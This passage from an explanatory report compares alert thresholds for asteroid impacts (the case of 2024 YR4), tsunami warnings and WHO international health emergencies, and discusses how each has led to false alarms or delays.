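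Kofler's *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard* puts the impact energy of 2024 YR4 at 2 to 30 megatons. At 8 megatons, the background impact frequency f is about 0.0057 per year, or one impact every 176 years. When the impact probability p peaked at 3.1%, the time to the possible impact, T, was 7.8 years, so the Palermo value P was log<sub>10</sub>(0.031 ÷ 0.045), or about −0.16. 2024 YR4, the most threatening asteroid in two decades, was therefore about 70% as likely to hit as an unknown object of similar or greater energy was over the same 7.8 years.

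That comparison depends on a very uncertain base rate. The American report estimates that 50-metre objects hit about once every 1,000 years. At that rate, the value for 2024 YR4 would be about +0.6, or four times the background. The notification threshold avoids this problem because it uses only the impact probability.

### The case of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile run by the ATLAS survey photographed asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. ATLAS reported four positions about three hours later, and observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia soon added more. The Minor Planet Center announced the discovery within 12 hours (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). All three orbit centres then found a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The asteroid reached Torino level 1 on 29 December.

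The impact probability passed 1% on 27 January 2025, which raised the rating to level 3. Two days later IAWN sent its notification, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). IAWN estimated the probability at 1.3% and the size at 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage possible up to 50 km from the impact. The risk corridor ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. IAWN said the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall back below 1%.

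It was less clear whether the asteroid met SMPAG's criteria, because its estimated size ranged from below 50 metres to above it. It easily met the brightness criterion, with an absolute magnitude of about 24 against a limit of 26. SMPAG nevertheless decided that it was too early to act and to keep monitoring the asteroid. In practice, the threshold led to a meeting and a judgement rather than automatic mission planning.

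Waiting made sense while new observations were arriving, but it would soon have become risky. The asteroid was expected to be too faint for ground-based telescopes from April 2025 until June 2028, only four and a half years before the possible impact. By American estimates, a spacecraft would need at least three years to build and six months to two years to reach its target. A deflected asteroid then needs time to drift off course. Patrick Michel, a member of IAWN's steering committee, says in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* that a successful mission was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. He adds that experts did not dwell on this in public because they were fairly sure the risk would disappear.

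On 4 February IAWN's steering committee agreed to send further notices only if the probability of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1% (the all-clear), or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. Settling the rules early meant nobody had to decide under pressure whether each new figure deserved an announcement. The rise from 1.3% to 3.1%, for instance, did not call for a new notice.

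Moonlight prevented observations from 9 to 15 February. The probability peaked on 18 February at 3.1%, or 2.8% according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 impact risk rises and falls* (2025). Observations from some of the world's largest telescopes then brought it down quickly. It was below 1% by 21 February, but IAWN kept monitoring to confirm the fall and did not send the all-clear, its *Final Notification* (2025), until 24 February, when the probability was 0.004%. The delay was sensible because the notification and the all-clear used the same 1% threshold, and an estimate hovering around it could otherwise have produced a series of contradictory messages. On 8 March, the three centres formally excluded a 2032 impact with Earth, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

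### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

An asteroid's possible positions on the day of closest approach can be pictured as a band in space, with every position equally likely. If Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, lies inside a band 1,000,000 km long, the chance of impact is the share of the band that Earth fills, about 1.3%. Better observations might shrink the band to 400,000 km. If Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3.2%. Once the band has shrunk so far that Earth lies outside it, the chance is close to zero.

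While the odds were climbing, ESA called the increase "an expected result" of better knowledge of the orbit. This did not mean that experts should have raised the estimate in advance, because the probability does not rise *on average*. When the band shrinks from 1,000,000 to 400,000 km, there is a 40% chance that Earth will still be inside it, which raises the probability to 3.2%, and a 60% chance that it will not, which reduces the probability to zero. The weighted average is the original 1.3%.

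Small improvements in the data usually raise the impact probability slightly. If the band shrinks by a tenth, the probability has a 90% chance of rising from 1.3% to 1.4% and a 10% chance of dropping to zero. An asteroid that is going to miss can therefore appear more dangerous night after night until the estimate suddenly drops to zero.

In the same model, the probability would reach 10% only if the band shrank to about 127,000 km with Earth still inside, and the chance of that was about 13%. IAWN could therefore have told governments in January that the probability would most likely never reach the level for planning on the ground. Real orbit calculations do not treat every position as equally likely, but the argument about averages holds for any well-calibrated estimate.

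### The remaining risk to the Moon

The all-clear applied only to Earth. Using James Webb Space Telescope observations from May 2025, astronomers put the chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032 at about 4%. That was higher than the peak probability for Earth, but IAWN's thresholds do not cover lunar impacts. Such an impact might endanger satellites orbiting Earth, as well as people and equipment on the Moon.

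*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) contains the figures that explain the 4% probability of a lunar impact. On one axis of the plane in which the asteroid will pass Earth, the 2025 data put it at −269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if its true position were between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has about 4% of its area in this range.

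Astronomers observed the asteroid with Webb again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was far too faint for ground-based telescopes. The new estimate was −280,610 km, with a standard error of 720 km. The strip was therefore about 28 standard errors away, which ruled out a lunar impact. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact with Earth over the next century, two years before ground-based telescopes could have seen the asteroid again.

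### False alarm or correct report?

IAWN's notification reported a low probability of impact, and the most likely outcome followed. The notification was not a false alarm in the strict sense, because IAWN did not ask anyone to take protective action.

As far as anyone can tell, the notification correctly reported a low probability. Three centres using different methods reached similar results, and the 2025 orbit later proved reliable. In February 2026 the asteroid was only half a standard error from its predicted position in the sky. The miss alone cannot show that 1.3% was the right figure, because a miss was also likely at 0.1% or 10%.

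People may still have taken it as an alarm. IAWN and SMPAG's criteria use the words "warn" and "alert", and newspapers reported each increase. In an article for The Conversation, the planetary defence researcher Toshi Hirabayashi argues that a probability without context may not guide the public well, and suggests waiting for more data or developing new measures of the threat. Waiting a month would have avoided the 2025 notification, and the possible impact would still have been almost eight years away. But NASA and ESA publish their calculations as they make them, so if IAWN had waited, the public would still have seen the number, but with less explanation. A better remedy is to publish the probability together with the chances that it will rise or disappear.

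Notifications may soon become more common. NASA's Davide Farnocchia told IAWN that a 1% impact probability for an object of this size was a once-in-50-years event, but Binzel expects such cases to become routine as new telescopes find more asteroids. Astronomers have found about 16,000 near-Earth asteroids of roughly this size, and about 215,000 more probably remain undiscovered. Raising the notification threshold to 10% would remove most of the messages about asteroids that later prove harmless. But if an asteroid faded from view with a 5% chance of impact, no rule would require IAWN to tell governments during the years before anyone could observe it again.

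## Thresholds set on a measured quantity: tsunami warnings

A tsunami can reach the nearest coast within half an hour of the earthquake that causes it, often before any instrument has measured the wave. Tsunami centres therefore use a *proxy threshold*, an alert threshold set on quantities they can measure within minutes (the earthquake's magnitude, depth and location) instead of on the wave itself. The proxy is inexact because two earthquakes of equal magnitude can move the seabed by very different amounts, and some tsunamis start without a large earthquake.

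### From the first tremor to a wave forecast

The Pacific warning system has operated since 1965. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) set it up after a tsunami from Chile crossed the ocean in 1960, and 46 states now belong to it. They share instrument readings, partly over the telecommunication network that weather services use. By 2014 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii was receiving data from nearly 500 seismic stations and more than 600 sea-level stations. Fifteen years earlier it had only about ten seismic stations outside Hawaii.

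UNESCO/IOC's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) sets out what happens after a large earthquake. The tremor reaches the first stations within about two minutes. By the eighth minute, analysts have a preliminary location, depth and magnitude, and by the tenth they send a first message. For an undersea earthquake less than 100 km deep, its content depends on the magnitude:

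| Magnitude | First message |
|---|---|
| 6.5 to 7.0 | No tsunami threat, though the sea level may fluctuate slightly |
| 7.1 to 7.5 | Possible threat to coasts within 300 km |
| 7.6 to 7.8 | Possible threat to coasts within 1,000 km |
| 7.9 or more | Possible threat to coasts a tsunami could reach within three hours |

Staff may depart from these rules if their scientific judgement differs. The distance limits exist because people close to the earthquake have no time to wait for a better estimate. Their governments get a notification based on magnitude alone, while governments farther away can wait for a forecast of the wave.

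That forecast takes about 40 minutes. A fuller seismic analysis shows how the fault moved, and a computer model then calculates the waves. Meanwhile, sensors on the deep seabed detect the change in water pressure as the tsunami passes overhead, and tide gauges measure the tsunami at the coast. Analysts compare these readings with the model and correct the forecast if necessary.

To get from the open sea to the shore, the centre uses an approximation called Green's law:

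height at coast = height offshore × (depth offshore ÷ depth at coast)<sup>1/4</sup>.

The centre sets the depth at the coast to 1 metre. A wave 20 cm high in water 1,000 metres deep would therefore grow to about 1.1 metres. The formula assumes a straight, open coastline. It can overestimate heights at small islands and underestimate them in harbours where the water sloshes back and forth.

Errors in the magnitude matter more. According to the guide, an error of 0.2 doubles or halves the forecast wave height, and even the fuller analysis can be off by that much for the largest earthquakes. This is why the first message contains no wave heights.

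### An international forecast and a national alert

Until October 2014 the Hawaii centre told each country whether it was under a "warning" or a "watch". A warning applied to coasts that a tsunami could reach within three hours, and a watch to those three to six hours away. McCreery, the centre's director, and Kong acknowledge in *PTWC New Enhanced Products for Pacific countries* (2014) that these rules relied on limited historical data and led to "significant over-warning".

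The centre issued six warnings between January 2013 and May 2014. In four of them, it estimated a higher magnitude than the later official figure. The largest error came in April 2014, when it put an earthquake near the Solomon Islands at 8.3 instead of 7.6, enough to make a wave forecast about 11 times too high. The centre took 81 minutes to cancel that warning and between 71 minutes and almost five hours to cancel the others. Not all six were false alarms, since the tsunami of February 2013 killed several people in the Solomon Islands.

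Hawaii had already learned that unnecessary evacuations can be dangerous and expensive. *Lessons Learned from past Tsunamis* (McCreery, Weinstein and Kong, 2025) reports that three out of four evacuations were for tsunamis that did no damage. In May 1986, the state government sent everyone home, and traffic was still jammed on the coast road when the waves arrived. A larger tsunami could have killed people who were there because of the evacuation. The evacuation also cost tens of millions of dollars in lost work and business.

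Officials drew two lessons. They now tell people outside the danger zone to stay where they are and those inside it to walk to safety. They also avoid the term "false alarm", because a tsunami did arrive, and call such events "non-destructive tsunamis". The new name is accurate about the wave, but it does not reduce the cost of evacuating. (Whether such episodes make people ignore later warnings is a separate question.)

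Over-warning was one reason for changing the system. The other was a conflict of authority: people became confused when the centre's "warning" or "watch" contradicted their own government's alert. At the member states' request, the centre stopped assigning alert levels to other countries and began to forecast wave heights in bands. UNESCO/IOC's guide suggests how governments might respond to each:

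| Forecast height above the tide | Likely danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 m | Generally none | None |
| 0.3 to 1 m | Strong currents, minor flooding of beaches and harbours | Clear the water; perhaps clear beaches and harbours |
| 1 to 3 m | Coastal flooding | Significant evacuation in most cases |
| Over 3 m | Major tsunami | Maximum evacuation |

Each government can choose different limits to suit its coast. It also decides when to give the all-clear, since waves can persist in a bay after the danger has passed elsewhere. The Hawaii centre still issues alerts for some American territory. In July 2025, for example, it placed Guam under a tsunami watch while sending other Pacific governments only a forecast.

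The change reduced the conflict but did not end it, because citizens can still read the centre's forecast even when their government keeps sole authority over the alert. Member states decided to keep the text forecasts public but to send detailed maps only to national contact points, because the public might misread the maps. After the tsunami of July 2025, Australia complained that the centre's public forecast had made it harder to explain its own finding of no threat.

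According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025), an insurance pool for Pacific island states pays out as soon as the centre issues a threat message covering a member's shores, provided that the country responds appropriately. The payment covers part of the cost of responding, even if the waves turn out to be small.

### The Indian Ocean, 2004

The earthquake off Sumatra on 26 December 2004 caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people, some as far away as Somalia, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Pacific tsunami shows the power of early warning systems* (2025). Staff in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes. Fifteen minutes after it began, they sent Pacific governments a bulletin in which they estimated its magnitude at 8.0 and correctly reported no threat to the Pacific. About an hour after the earthquake, they raised their estimate to 8.5 and mentioned a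 possible tsunami near the source.

Both figures were far below the final magnitude of about 9.2. The fault broke along some 1,000 km over roughly ten minutes. But under the rules of 2014, even a magnitude of 8.0 would have led to a notification for every coast the waves could reach within three hours, including those of Thailand and Sri Lanka. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 people died.

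The Indian Ocean had no system for passing such a message on. The Hawaii centre had no mandate to warn the countries at risk, no agreed contacts in most of them, and few sea-level gauges to confirm the wave. Most of those countries also had no way to alert people on the beaches. The centre's staff learned of the destruction from news reports more than three hours after the earthquake. A better magnitude estimate would have saved few lives without a way to get warnings to people on the coast.

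Faster messages would have helped much less in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the first waves arrived in about 20 minutes. On a coast that close to the earthquake, strong shaking or a retreating sea may be the only warning that comes in time.

UNESCO's member states set up an Indian Ocean warning system after the 2004 tsunami. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii helped issue interim advisories from 2005 to 2012, and centres in Australia, India and Indonesia now provide the regional forecasts.

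### Data from the nuclear test-ban network

The 2004 disaster also led to a new use for sensors that governments had built to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network that includes 170 seismic stations and others that detect explosions under water and in the atmosphere. The seismic stations record earthquakes as well as underground tests. They recorded the Sumatra earthquake, but the recordings went to the treaty's signatories for checking compliance, and no arrangement existed to send the data straight to tsunami centres.

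Sharing the data required a political decision because the signatories had agreed to collect them for verification, under confidentiality rules. In March 2005 the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force began sending the data to tsunami centres on a trial basis. In November 2006 its member states approved a permanent arrangement for centres that UNESCO recognises. Japan signed the first formal agreement in 2008, and about 20 other countries have since signed agreements.

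Using the stations for tsunami warnings did not require states to change the treaty or reveal how they judge a suspected test. Tsunami centres receive the raw signals as they arrive and do their own analysis. The stations are useful for this because they transmit continuously and reliably, sometimes from places with few other instruments. Their data can make the first estimate of an earthquake faster and more accurate, but do not improve how well magnitude predicts the size of the wave.

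### Hunga Tonga, 2022

The underwater volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai erupted on 15 January 2022 and sent tsunami waves across the Pacific. Seismologists gave the eruption a magnitude of 5.8. Under the centre's rules, an earthquake below magnitude 6.5 does not require even a statement of no threat. Yet waves several metres high struck Tonga, where at least three people died, and two people drowned in Peru, about 10,000 km away.

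The forecasting models also failed. They start from a movement of the seabed, but much of this tsunami came from a pressure wave in the air, which pushed on the sea as it crossed the ocean. The pressure wave travelled faster than an ordinary tsunami, so the first waves reached Japan hours earlier than standard calculations predicted. Japan's weather agency initially expected no damage. Around midnight, after a gauge in the south recorded a wave of 1.2 metres, the agency issued a warning, and local authorities told about 230,000 people to evacuate.

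Lowering the magnitude threshold to 5.8 would have caused frequent false alarms, because earthquakes of that size occur several times a week worldwide and almost none cause a dangerous tsunami. Sea level is a better trigger than magnitude for a volcanic source, and the Pacific system has since adopted procedures for this volcano that rely on nearby gauges. These procedures give a shorter lead time, because the wave must reach a gauge before anyone sends a message.

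All 53 of the test-ban network's working stations for detecting atmospheric explosions recorded the eruption. Their data could show that there had been an enormous explosion, but not how high the waves would be.

### Kamchatka, 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka at 23:24 UTC on 29 July 2025 tested the system on the kind of event it was designed for. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued its first message, *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025), at 23:34. As in 2004, the preliminary magnitude was 8.0, which put Russia and Japan within the three-hour limit. The centre expected the first wave to reach the Russian city of Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky at 23:58, so a notification based on magnitude could arrive there in time, but the first forecast of wave heights, at 00:16, came too late.

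By then the centre had raised the magnitude to 8.7. If the guide's rule of thumb holds over such a wide range, that change alone would multiply the expected wave heights by about 11. The new forecast was for waves of more than 3 metres in parts of Russia and the remote north-western Hawaiian Islands, and 1 to 3 metres in Japan and the main Hawaiian Islands. At 01:07 the centre extended the forecast to the whole Pacific.

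Governments also had to revise their alerts. Fiji's seismologists announced at 00:07 that preliminary information showed no threat, but issued a tsunami watch at 01:40. The US National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska first issued an advisory for the western Aleutian Islands. At 00:19 it raised this to a warning and put the coast from Alaska to the Mexican border under a watch or an advisory. After its first wave forecast, it cancelled the watch for part of Alaska.

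Measurements of the wave soon confirmed the higher magnitude. About 35 minutes after the earthquake, the nearest deep-ocean sensor recorded a peak of 0.85 metres, the second-highest reading ever from such a sensor, according to UNESCO/IOC's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025). The modelled earthquake source that best matched this reading had a magnitude of 8.7. Using data from two more sensors, American researchers had a final model of the source after about an hour and a half.

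The table compares the 01:07 forecast with what happened. The figure for Russia is *run-up*, the highest point the water reached on land, so it cannot be compared with the others.

| Coast | Forecast | Observed | People evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | over 3 m | run-up of up to 19 m | 2,700 in the Sakhalin region |
| Japan | 1 to 3 m | over 0.6 m at many places in the north | 24,891 |
| Chile | 1 to 3 m | 1.12 m at Coliumo | over 1 million |
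| Ecuador | over 3 m | 1.04 m at Baltra in the Galápagos | over 2,300 in the Galápagos |
| Solomon Islands | 1 to 3 m | 0.3 to 0.5 m | none reported |

The figure for Japan comes from the government's reply to UNESCO/IOC's survey and is far below the 1.9 million evacuees that Global Issues and PreventionWeb report. The larger figure appears to be the number of people authorities told to leave, since CTIF (2025), an international fire service association, describes about two million as under evacuation advisories. The smaller one probably leaves out people who walked uphill without registering anywhere. Even allowing for them, an evacuation order is poor evidence of how many people moved.

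Russia reported damage but no deaths from the tsunami. Far from the source, the waves were mostly modest for such a strong earthquake. UNESCO/IOC's assessment attributes this partly to the depth of the slip, which was mainly 20 to 45 km down, with very little near the seabed. The fault also moved less than in some earthquakes of the same strength, a difference that a magnitude rule would not take into account. CEDIM's *Kamtschatka Tsunami (Pazifikraum, Juli 2025)* (2025), a German report, estimates about 10 metres of slip, compared with about 16 metres in Chile's magnitude 8.8 earthquake of 2010.

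The Solomon Islands called the Hawaii centre's forecast a false alarm. A second regional centre, run by Japan, had forecast waves of 0.3 to 1 metre there, much closer to those that arrived. French Polynesia also judged the Hawaii centre's forecast too high and attributed the error mainly to the centre's model of the earthquake. Having two centres that work from different assumptions can expose such errors, but a small country then has to choose which forecast to follow.

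Chile's evacuation was the largest of all, and DW (2025) reports that the tsunami did no damage there. The magnitude rule was not responsible, because waves reached Hawaii about six hours after the earthquake and Chile many hours later, so Chilean officials had time to see readings from across the Pacific. One Hawaiian gauge had recorded 1.74 metres, so there was little reason to lower the alert. The wave at Coliumo then fell within the forecast band, for which the guide generally recommends a significant evacuation. The alert was correct on wave height, but judged by damage it was a false alarm for more than a million people.

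More detailed forecasts could reduce that cost by letting officials evacuate only the most exposed parts of a coast. Hawaii's emergency managers asked for this after the Kamchatka tsunami. Their sirens had again caused traffic jams, although this time the streets were clear before the waves arrived.

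## Thresholds set as criteria for judgement: international health emergencies

The International Health Regulations, under which states and the World Health Organization (WHO) inform one another about dangerous outbreaks, rely on questions and definitions that officials have to interpret. This is because nobody can calculate the chance that a cluster of fever cases will become a pandemic the way astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, and there is no single measurement to use as a proxy, as there is for tsunamis. One set of criteria determines when a state must notify WHO of an event, and another determines when WHO's Director-General should declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, an alert to all states.

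WHO's members adopted the Regulations in their present form in 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and made major amendments in 2024. By December 2025, 197 states were parties.

### From a clinic to WHO

Local health workers must report illness or deaths above the level expected for the time and place. National officials should be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours. If the event qualifies, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office that WHO can reach day and night. A state that follows these rules can therefore take up to three days to notify WHO after national officials receive a report.

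Officials make this assessment with a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. The current version, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), treats events differently according to the disease:

- A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. (Some proposals for reporting AI incidents borrow this kind of list.)
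- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola always require an assessment, as do diseases of special regional concern, such as dengue.
- Any other event of potential international concern also requires an assessment, even if nobody knows the cause.

The assessment consists of four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
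2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Notification is required if at least two of the four answers are yes, as they are in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. A few unexplained deaths from pneumonia could qualify as serious and unusual before anyone knew whether the disease spread between people. Under the guidance, officials can also call an event serious when few or no people have fallen ill, so Annex 2 can trigger a notification before harm occurs.

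The questions contain no numbers. One test in the guidance is whether the number of cases or deaths is "large for the given place, time or population", so the same rule can apply to plague in a village and influenza in a city. A request for information from foreign officials or the international media is enough for a yes to the fourth question, so an event can move closer to the threshold by attracting attention, without becoming more dangerous. One justification for this is that the Regulations are also meant to prevent needless disruption to trade and travel.

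When officials have too little information to answer the questions, the Regulations encourage them to consult WHO anyway.

### Unofficial reports and verification

WHO can use news reports, laboratories and other unofficial sources without waiting for a state to notify it, but it must ask the state concerned for verification before acting on them. The state has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. WHO learned of the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan from unofficial reports on 31 December 2019, asked China about it the next day and received details of 44 cases on 3 January. States must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about cases that travellers have carried across a border.

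WHO must offer to help the state assess the danger. If the state refuses, WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough to justify it. However, WHO generally cannot circulate information that a state has itself notified until the Director-General has declared an emergency, WHO has confirmed international spread, control measures look likely to fail, or international control measures are needed immediately.

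### Do officials apply the questions consistently?

In 2009 Thomas Haustein and colleagues sent ten fictitious events to the responsible offices in 193 countries and asked which ones they would notify. About 74% replied. A median of 82% of the offices agreed with an expert panel on the five events it had judged notifiable, and a median of 51% agreed with it on the other five.

At 82% agreement, two randomly chosen countries would give the same answer about 70% of the time. At 51%, they would do so half the time, no better than chance. Most of the mistakes were unnecessary notifications, the safer kind. But the officials had nothing at stake in the exercise, whereas a real notification can reduce a country's trade and tourism, so real mistakes may more often be failures to notify.

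Consistent answers to the Annex 2 questions could still be wrong. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* measures the accuracy of Annex 2 on a set of emerging-disease events. The questions identified 95.6% of the events that were of international concern, but also flagged 62% of those that were not. Only 35.8% of the resulting notifications would have been for events of international concern.

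These figures imply that about 27% of the events in the sample were of international concern. If the base rate were 5%, only about 7.5% of notifications would be for such events. In practice the share would probably be higher, because officials would dismiss obviously minor events before applying the flowchart. The paper argues that the low threshold is justified because a miss would be much worse than an unnecessary notification, as long as WHO does not receive too many. It also cites a finding of little evidence that states used Annex 2 routinely. If they did not, its measured accuracy may have had little effect on which events were reported to WHO.

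### How WHO declares an emergency

The Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. Many outbreaks near a border pose some risk to a neighbour and might benefit from outside help, so whether an outbreak qualifies depends largely on whether it is "extraordinary", a term the Regulations do not define.

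The Director-General must consider information from the affected states, Annex 2, the scientific evidence, the risks to health and international traffic, and the advice of an Emergency Committee. The Director-General selects the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be a nominee of an affected state. That state may present its case to the committee but may not delay the meeting. The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

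If the affected states agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare one and then consult the committee about what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee must first consider whether there is an emergency. Until 2026, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring an emergency.

A declaration comes with *temporary recommendations* on matters such as testing, vaccination and travel. They are not binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Ending an emergency follows the same procedure as declaring one. In September 2025, for example, WHO ended the emergency it had declared in August 2024 over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox.

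### Influenza in 2009: spread without severity

The first declaration under the Regulations came on 25 April 2009, soon after laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. The declaration was easy to defend because Mexico was reporting dozens of deaths from severe pneumonia and nobody knew how many mild cases there were.

The main controversy concerned a separate scale that WHO used only for influenza. On 11 June WHO moved to phase 6, the highest, and announced a pandemic. That phase required sustained spread in communities in at least two of WHO's regions, but no particular severity. The same day, Director-General Margaret Chan described the pandemic as moderate in severity. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO announced a pandemic, so the announcement committed them to large purchases.

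Researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 280,000 people in its first year, similar to the number who die in an ordinary influenza season, though far more of the dead were under 65. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and concealing its advisers' links with industry. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO, but criticised it for having no consistent measure of severity. WHO had correctly reported how far the virus had spread, but governments had tied expensive actions to a threshold that did not measure how much harm the virus would do.

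### Three Ebola epidemics

WHO has declared emergencies over three Ebola epidemics, at very different stages:

| Epidemic | Outbreak announced | Emergency declared | Cases reported by then | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | about 1,700 | about 28,600 |
| Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | about 2,500 | about 3,500 |
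| Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | 11,613 confirmed by 17 November 2026 |

Ebola had spread from Guinea to Liberia by the end of March 2014, which was already evidence of international spread. But the Emergency Committee did not meet until August, when it unanimously advised declaring an emergency. The delay was in convening the committee, and the Regulations do not specify when the Director-General must do so.

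During the 2018–19 epidemic, the committee met promptly but advised against a declaration three times. The third time was in June 2019, just after the disease had reached Uganda. Members agreed that the event was extraordinary and could spread further, but thought that formal recommendations would not improve the response. Some also feared that a declaration would lead other countries to restrict travel and trade. They changed their advice in July, after a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border.

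The committee effectively set a higher threshold than the legal definition by considering the side effects of an alert when it decided whether there was an emergency. Under that definition, the test is whether an event may *require* a coordinated response, and a response already under way is no evidence that it does not. Weighing side effects is sensible under the cost-loss rule, but the Regulations address them separately, by requiring the Director-General to choose recommendations that restrict trade and travel no more than necessary.

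The 2026 epidemic involved Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus consulted both governments and declared an emergency before convening the committee, which no Director-General had done before, according to WHO (2026). The committee agreed two days later.

Few cases had been confirmed, but other evidence suggested there were many more. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, clusters of unexplained deaths had appeared across Ituri province, and two apparently unconnected patients had been found in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) concludes that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the reported figures. This was correct, as three days after the declaration the Democratic Republic of the Congo had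 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones.

The early alert did not prevent a very large epidemic. By 17 November, 5,678 people with confirmed infections had died, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the Director-General kept the emergency in force the next day. The virus had been spreading for some time before anyone detected it, in a region with armed conflict and a mobile mining population. In the three weeks to 17 November, 452 of 720 deaths occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still finding many patients too late. The epidemic might have been worse without the declaration, but declaring an emergency quickly could not make up for the delay in detecting the virus.

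### COVID-19: a divided committee

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020, could not agree, and met again the next day, when it was still almost evenly split. WHO knew of 557 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given that the only options were to declare one or not, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

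Tedros waited until the committee met again on 30 January, when it supported a declaration. By then there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, 14 times as many as a week earlier. Of these, 83 were in 18 countries outside China, three of which had found transmission between people.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response in 2021, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. The evidence supports that view, because the disease had already reached several countries and the definition requires only a risk of spread. Waiting for new data was a reasonable instinct, but the benefit of acting falls quickly in a fast-growing epidemic.

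It is less clear how much the lost week mattered, because the panel also found that most governments did little in February, after WHO had declared the emergency. Many took strong measures only in March, around the time Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time.

### Mpox: a declaration against the majority

In July 2022 the WHO Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international health emergency over mpox, although nine members of the emergency committee had opposed it and six had supported it. This was the first time a Director-General had gone against a majority of the committee. About 16,000 people in 75 countries had caught the disease, but only five had died. Opponents pointed out that nearly all cases were among men who have sex with men, with little sign of wider spread, and feared that a declaration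 would increase stigma. Supporters stressed that the disease was spreading in new ways and in countries that had rarely or never seen it.

Tedros concluded that the outbreak met the definition, and it plainly met the part about international spread. Most of the disagreement was about whether so few deaths could justify the highest alert WHO then had, and whether the alert would help the people most at risk. By the time the emergency ended in May 2023, there had been about 87,000 confirmed cases and 140 deaths. The response and changes in people's behaviour probably reduced those totals, so they do not show who was right.

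### One emergency or several levels

An emergency is either declared or not, so mpox, with few deaths, falls into the same category as COVID-19, with millions. The Director-General must also apply the same threshold to cheap measures, such as sending test kits, as to recommendations that could disrupt an economy. Intermediate levels, like those in the earlier example of weather warnings, would avoid this.

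In 2015, an expert panel that reviewed WHO's response to Ebola proposed an intermediate level of alert. Another committee that reviewed the Regulations after COVID-19 preferred a "World Alert and Response Notice", which WHO could issue for events that did not yet qualify as emergencies.

There are good reasons for caution about an intermediate alert level. Governments might impose travel bans at that level too, which would cause reporting states economic harm sooner and more often. A divided committee might also settle on the middle level when the evidence justified declaring a full emergency. In January 2020, an intermediate alert might have come a week before the emergency declaration or delayed that declaration further.

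WHO already grades its assessments within an emergency. In May 2026 it rated the Ebola risk as very high for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for the rest of the world. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) advises the two affected countries to screen departing travellers, their neighbours to prepare laboratories and response teams, and other states mainly to inform travellers and watch for imported cases. WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. This partly answers the complaint about a single level, but WHO can issue these graded recommendations only after the Director-General has declared an emergency.

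### What the 2024 amendments changed

After COVID-19, WHO's members negotiated amendments to the Regulations alongside a new pandemic treaty, as Berman (2024) describes. They submitted more than 300 proposals and, on 1 June 2024, adopted a much smaller set, which came into force on 19 September 2025.

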